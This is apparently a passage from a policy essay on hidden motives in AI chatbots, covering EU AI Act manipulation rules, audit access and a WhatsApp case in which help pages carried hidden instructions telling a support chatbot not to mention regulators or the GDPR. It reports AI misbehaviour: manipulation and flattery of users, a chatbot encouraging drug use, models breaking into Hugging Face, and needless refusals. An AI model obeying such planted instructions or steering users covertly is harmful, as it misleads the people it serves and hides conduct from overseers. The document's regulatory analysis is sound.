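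LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, but the design gives up a good deal of usefulness. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold what it knows, though he expects it not to lie. Developers could not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, or train the predictor on the real-world outcomes of its answers. The accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation.

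A system that outputs probabilities needs other code around it to become a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry about competitiveness by saying that ordinary code around the predictor can search, use tools and take actions. But an operator could write code that uses the predictor to find which of sixteen replies is most likely to make a customer buy, then sends her that reply. The product would be manipulative even though the predictor was honest. The paper's safety argument does not cover such misuse.

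LawZero also proposes using the predictor to check the replies of other AI systems and block harmful ones. That would let developers keep their existing chatbots, but it would bring back the problem of false alarms when harmful replies are rare.

### Influence that users need

A chatbot sometimes has to change a user's mind to help them. Someone who plans to sleep off a head injury needs a reply that alarms her enough to go to hospital, but a filter against urgency or appeals to fear might block it. Similarly, penalizing a chatbot during training for changing users' beliefs would discourage it from talking a gambler out of betting his savings.

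Withholding an answer can also influence people or put them at risk. Bengio and colleagues base their proposed safeguard on the assumption that giving no answer is the cautious choice, but they note that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Srivastav and colleagues count vague answers and needless refusals among their ten hidden intentions because these shape what people conclude.

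Developers can still rule out some methods, such as inventing facts or using a customer's distress as a reason to buy. Jiang and colleagues' rule allows a chatbot to comfort a worried customer, explain the costs or use her situation to argue against the sale. But the washing-machine reply used no forbidden method. If the old machine was about to fail again, the same words would have been good advice, so a rule about wording can't exclude the biased reply without excluding the helpful one.

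## Who can check the developer, and what does the law require?

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen and gave instructions to an AI. One instruction, about people who want to delete their account but have lost the phone or number required, read, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Meta, which owns WhatsApp, trains its own models, so users had no separate developer to ask for an explanation.

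### The instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless. One was an instruction to the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026).

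Under the passage on deletion, the chatbot had to explain the waiting periods of 30 days after deactivation or 120 days without use (365 in the US). It was not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone. Once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, a second passage barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user had brought them up. Yet WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another authority.

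The evidence that the text existed is strong. Redact has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the Internet Archive's copies of the deletion page. The passage appears in the copy from 9 October but not in the one from 18 October. WhatsApp also confirmed to the magazine WIRED that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot. It said a bug, since fixed, had put them in the pages. It also said it wants its support chatbots to give good advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

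That reply explains the second passage better than the first. A company may have good reason to stop a chatbot from interpreting the GDPR for someone who is threatening to sue. But telling a user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and the privacy policy already includes that information. The bug explains why outsiders could read the instructions, but not why someone wrote them. Removing the instructions from the public pages also doesn't show that the chatbot no longer receives them.

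Redact read the chatbot's instructions but not its answers, so it is also unclear whether the chatbot ever obeyed them. Before the text disappeared, an investigator could have posed as a user with a lost phone and counted how often the chatbot mentioned a regulator. Even a count of zero would have been weak evidence that it obeyed, since a support chatbot might never mention regulators even without the instructions. WhatsApp could settle the question by running the same conversations with and without the passage. Outsiders can try this with the archived page and another company's model, but that would only show that such text can work, not how it affected WhatsApp's users.

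### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when all of its conditions are met. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the Commission's guidelines interpret each condition.

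| Condition | How the guidelines interpret it | A chatbot that recommends a new washing machine to 53% of people instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system | Developers and operators each have duties | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | These work below awareness, exploit biases or weaknesses, or mislead | Doubtful, because every statement is true |
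| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and decide differently | Possible for some buyers |
| This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Physical, psychological or financial harm | Doubtful |
| A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm | The guidelines analyse this separately from the other four | Visible only in the totals |

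The words "or the effect" matter most for motives that arise by accident. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and the final text added effects that nobody intended. The guidelines apply the ban even if neither the developer nor the operator meant to cause harm, although the word "purposefully" seems to suggest otherwise. They make an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. The therapy chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which learned from ratings to encourage drug use, could therefore break the law if a company released it without such precautions. A chatbot that merely makes things up does not break the law, provided the developer has warned users that this can happen.

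The harm condition excludes many of the hidden motives that a developer would find hardest to detect. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of the ban, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. A woman who buys the €600 machine instead of paying €140 for the repair spends €460 more but gets a new machine. If a million people asked and all followed the advice, the tilt would lead 30,000 more of them to buy, and they would spend an extra €13.8 million. Scale counts under the guidelines, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the effect on each person must still be significant.

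Causation is also hard to show for any one buyer. The chatbot recommends a new machine to 530,000 of the million, and an unbiased adviser would have recommended one to 500,000 anyway. For a buyer who was recommended a new machine, the chance that the tilt changed the advice is therefore only about 6%. The law also protects groups of people, so an authority might rely on the totals, but it would still need to show significant harm.

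Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Significant harm is a condition here too. One of the guidelines' examples is a therapy chatbot that exploits people's cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The money trouble that models exploited in the study by Jiang and colleagues might count as such a vulnerability, but ordinary anxiety would have to come under the broader ban.

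Older laws sometimes require less proof. Under EU consumer law, an authority only needs to show that a commercial practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision to buy. This test suits the washing machine case much better than the AI Act does, although the "average consumer" is a poor standard when a chatbot adapts its pitch to each person. For the WhatsApp instructions, the GDPR's requirement to handle personal data fairly is probably more useful than the AI Act's manipulation ban, because the usual wait for deletion outside the US, about 120 days, may not count as significant harm.

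### Who enforces the rules

The Commission's AI Office gained its main powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order changes, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) by the Chinese business news service Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market. The fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For breaches of Article 5, the ceiling is 7% or €35 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives that figure for a ban on AI "nudifiers", which joined the Article 5 list on 2 December.

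An outside check would need these powers, but the office has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also depends on finding out when something has gone wrong. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

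National authorities would mostly oversee the household-advice site, because it builds on another company's model. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their contact point, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so. The regulators responsible for an operator's hidden sales goal, the easiest kind of hidden goal to create, may therefore be the least prepared.

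Since August, chatbots have also had to tell people that they are talking to an AI. This rule does little against a hidden motive. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label did not change how persuasive the chatbot was, but showing people the chatbot's instructions, which the law does not require, halved its effect.

### Manipulation as a large-scale risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, differs from Article 5 in treating harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most powerful models must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially in long conversations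 where people can't detect the influence. Flattery that reached 500 million people might qualify, but a shop's chatbot favouring one brand almost certainly would not.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Testers like those who had doubts about GPT-4o would then know whom to convince. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

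OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite choices about manipulation in their safety frameworks in 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the catastrophic risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse such as influence operations. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could cause severe, large-scale harm. A model that reaches the threshold triggers a safety review.

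OpenAI's decision is reasonable in that its framework is for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion rarely causes such harm in a way that a test before release could measure. But the other measures mainly either target users who misuse the chatbot or rely on the model following written rules, and neither kind works well when the chatbot itself has acquired the motive. Nine days after OpenAI published the new framework, it began releasing the flattering GPT-4o. The old framework would probably not have stopped the release either, because it measured how persuasive a model was, not how much it flattered people.

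Google DeepMind's threshold has the same gap. It concerns what a model can do, but a hidden motive concerns what a model tends to do. A mediocre persuader that steers every purchase toward a sponsor would never cross the threshold, even though a highly persuasive model with no agenda could. A framework that aims to cover hidden motives needs to measure both capability and tendency.

### What American state laws would reveal

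California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. But it defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, a model committing crimes or cyberattacks without human control, or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer must report a model that deceives the company to escape its controls, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, but need not report one that deceives customers about washing machines. The law would probably not protect an employee who revealed that a model favors a brand.

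New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. In all three states, what the public learns about persuasion depends largely on what each company puts in its framework. Google's framework includes manipulation, so Google may have to show what it has done about manipulation. Auditors would have little reason to examine persuasion if a company's framework leaves it out.

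### What outsiders can learn from each kind of access

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | A written sales goal or political instruction | Text that the chatbot reads later, aims from training, and any difference from the live version |
| Transcripts | The advice that people received | Missing advice, and what the chatbot told everyone else |
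| Programming access (API) | Small differences, through thousands of controlled comparisons | The consumer product's prompt, memory and search results |
| Training data | Planted text and faulty examples | Tilts that come from ratings or from the mix of ordinary pages |
| Model internals | Signs of a sales aim or of suspicion about a test | The reason for a slight tilt, which may leave no readable trace |

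Published prompts are the easiest of these for a company to provide, and after the "white genocide" episode xAI promised to publish Grok's. Publishing prompts makes an overnight edit easier to spot if the company keeps the public copy up to date, which outsiders can't verify. But Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's opinions without any instruction to do so, which a published prompt wouldn't reveal. And WhatsApp's instructions were in help pages, so even an accurate copy of the system prompt might not have contained them. A useful disclosure rule would have to cover everything the company adds to a conversation, including the documents it gives the chatbot to read.

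Examining transcripts can conflict with users' privacy. *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta introduced a temporary mode for talking to its assistant on WhatsApp, in which the company can neither read nor save the conversation. People with health or money problems have good reasons to want this, but a manipulative chatbot might also target them, and neither Meta nor a regulator can later examine what it told them. Users could donate conversations to researchers instead, but the donors would not be a random sample.

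Outsiders can use the API to count how often a model behaves in a given way, but the results may not apply to the chatbot on the website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and API drew on largely different sources. Companies usually keep training data and model internals private, though an AI Office evaluation could open them to inspection. That access matters because, in the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, the one team that failed could only talk to the model.

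The kind of access an authority needs depends on what it suspects. For the WhatsApp instructions, it would need the chatbot's past instructions, the record of who changed them, and a few hundred support conversations from before 18 October, but not the model's internals. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission, WhatsApp's lead privacy regulator, had recently held talks with several technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and the training of models.

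### Can a ban work without reliable detection?

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI will remain hard to enforce until auditors have better methods for detecting rare behaviour that nobody has described in advance. The EU prohibits manipulative systems and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics opposes them, but an authority can only act on manipulation it can recognise, and the AI judges in the researchers' tests were unreliable.

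This is convincing if an authority has only replies to read. But companies that plant a motive on purpose leave other evidence, such as prompts, contracts, emails and employees who know about it. Redact found WhatsApp's instructions by reading web pages, without judging any replies. Deterrence also doesn't require catching most offenders. A company that expected to earn €2 million from a hidden sales instruction would lose money on average if the chance of a €35 million fine were above about 6%. This calculation assumes the maximum fine, and the deterrent works only if the authority can also prove significant harm.

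A developer that gives a chatbot a hidden motive by accident hasn't weighed the fine beforehand, so the law has to address these cases through duties to test and keep records. An authority can check whether a company ran a test, kept its old prompts and investigated complaints, even if the test is unreliable. The guidelines already encourage these steps by excusing incidental manipulation when the company took appropriate precautions. Without that exception, a company might avoid looking for hidden motives because the findings could be used as evidence against it.

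A company can fulfil such duties and still test for the wrong thing. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-4o before release, but not for flattery. Developers will train their models to pass any tests that regulators require, but if regulators let developers choose the tests, few will look for a preference that increases their own sales.

The authority could reduce this problem by choosing some of the questions and keeping them secret until the test. For example, it could make a developer ask the new model and the previous one 4,350 questions each about household purchases, and report how often each model recommended buying. That would be enough to detect a difference of three percentage points, and the authority would not have to judge whether any single reply was manipulative. It would still have to decide what recommendation rate is fair, since the previous model might have the same tilt.
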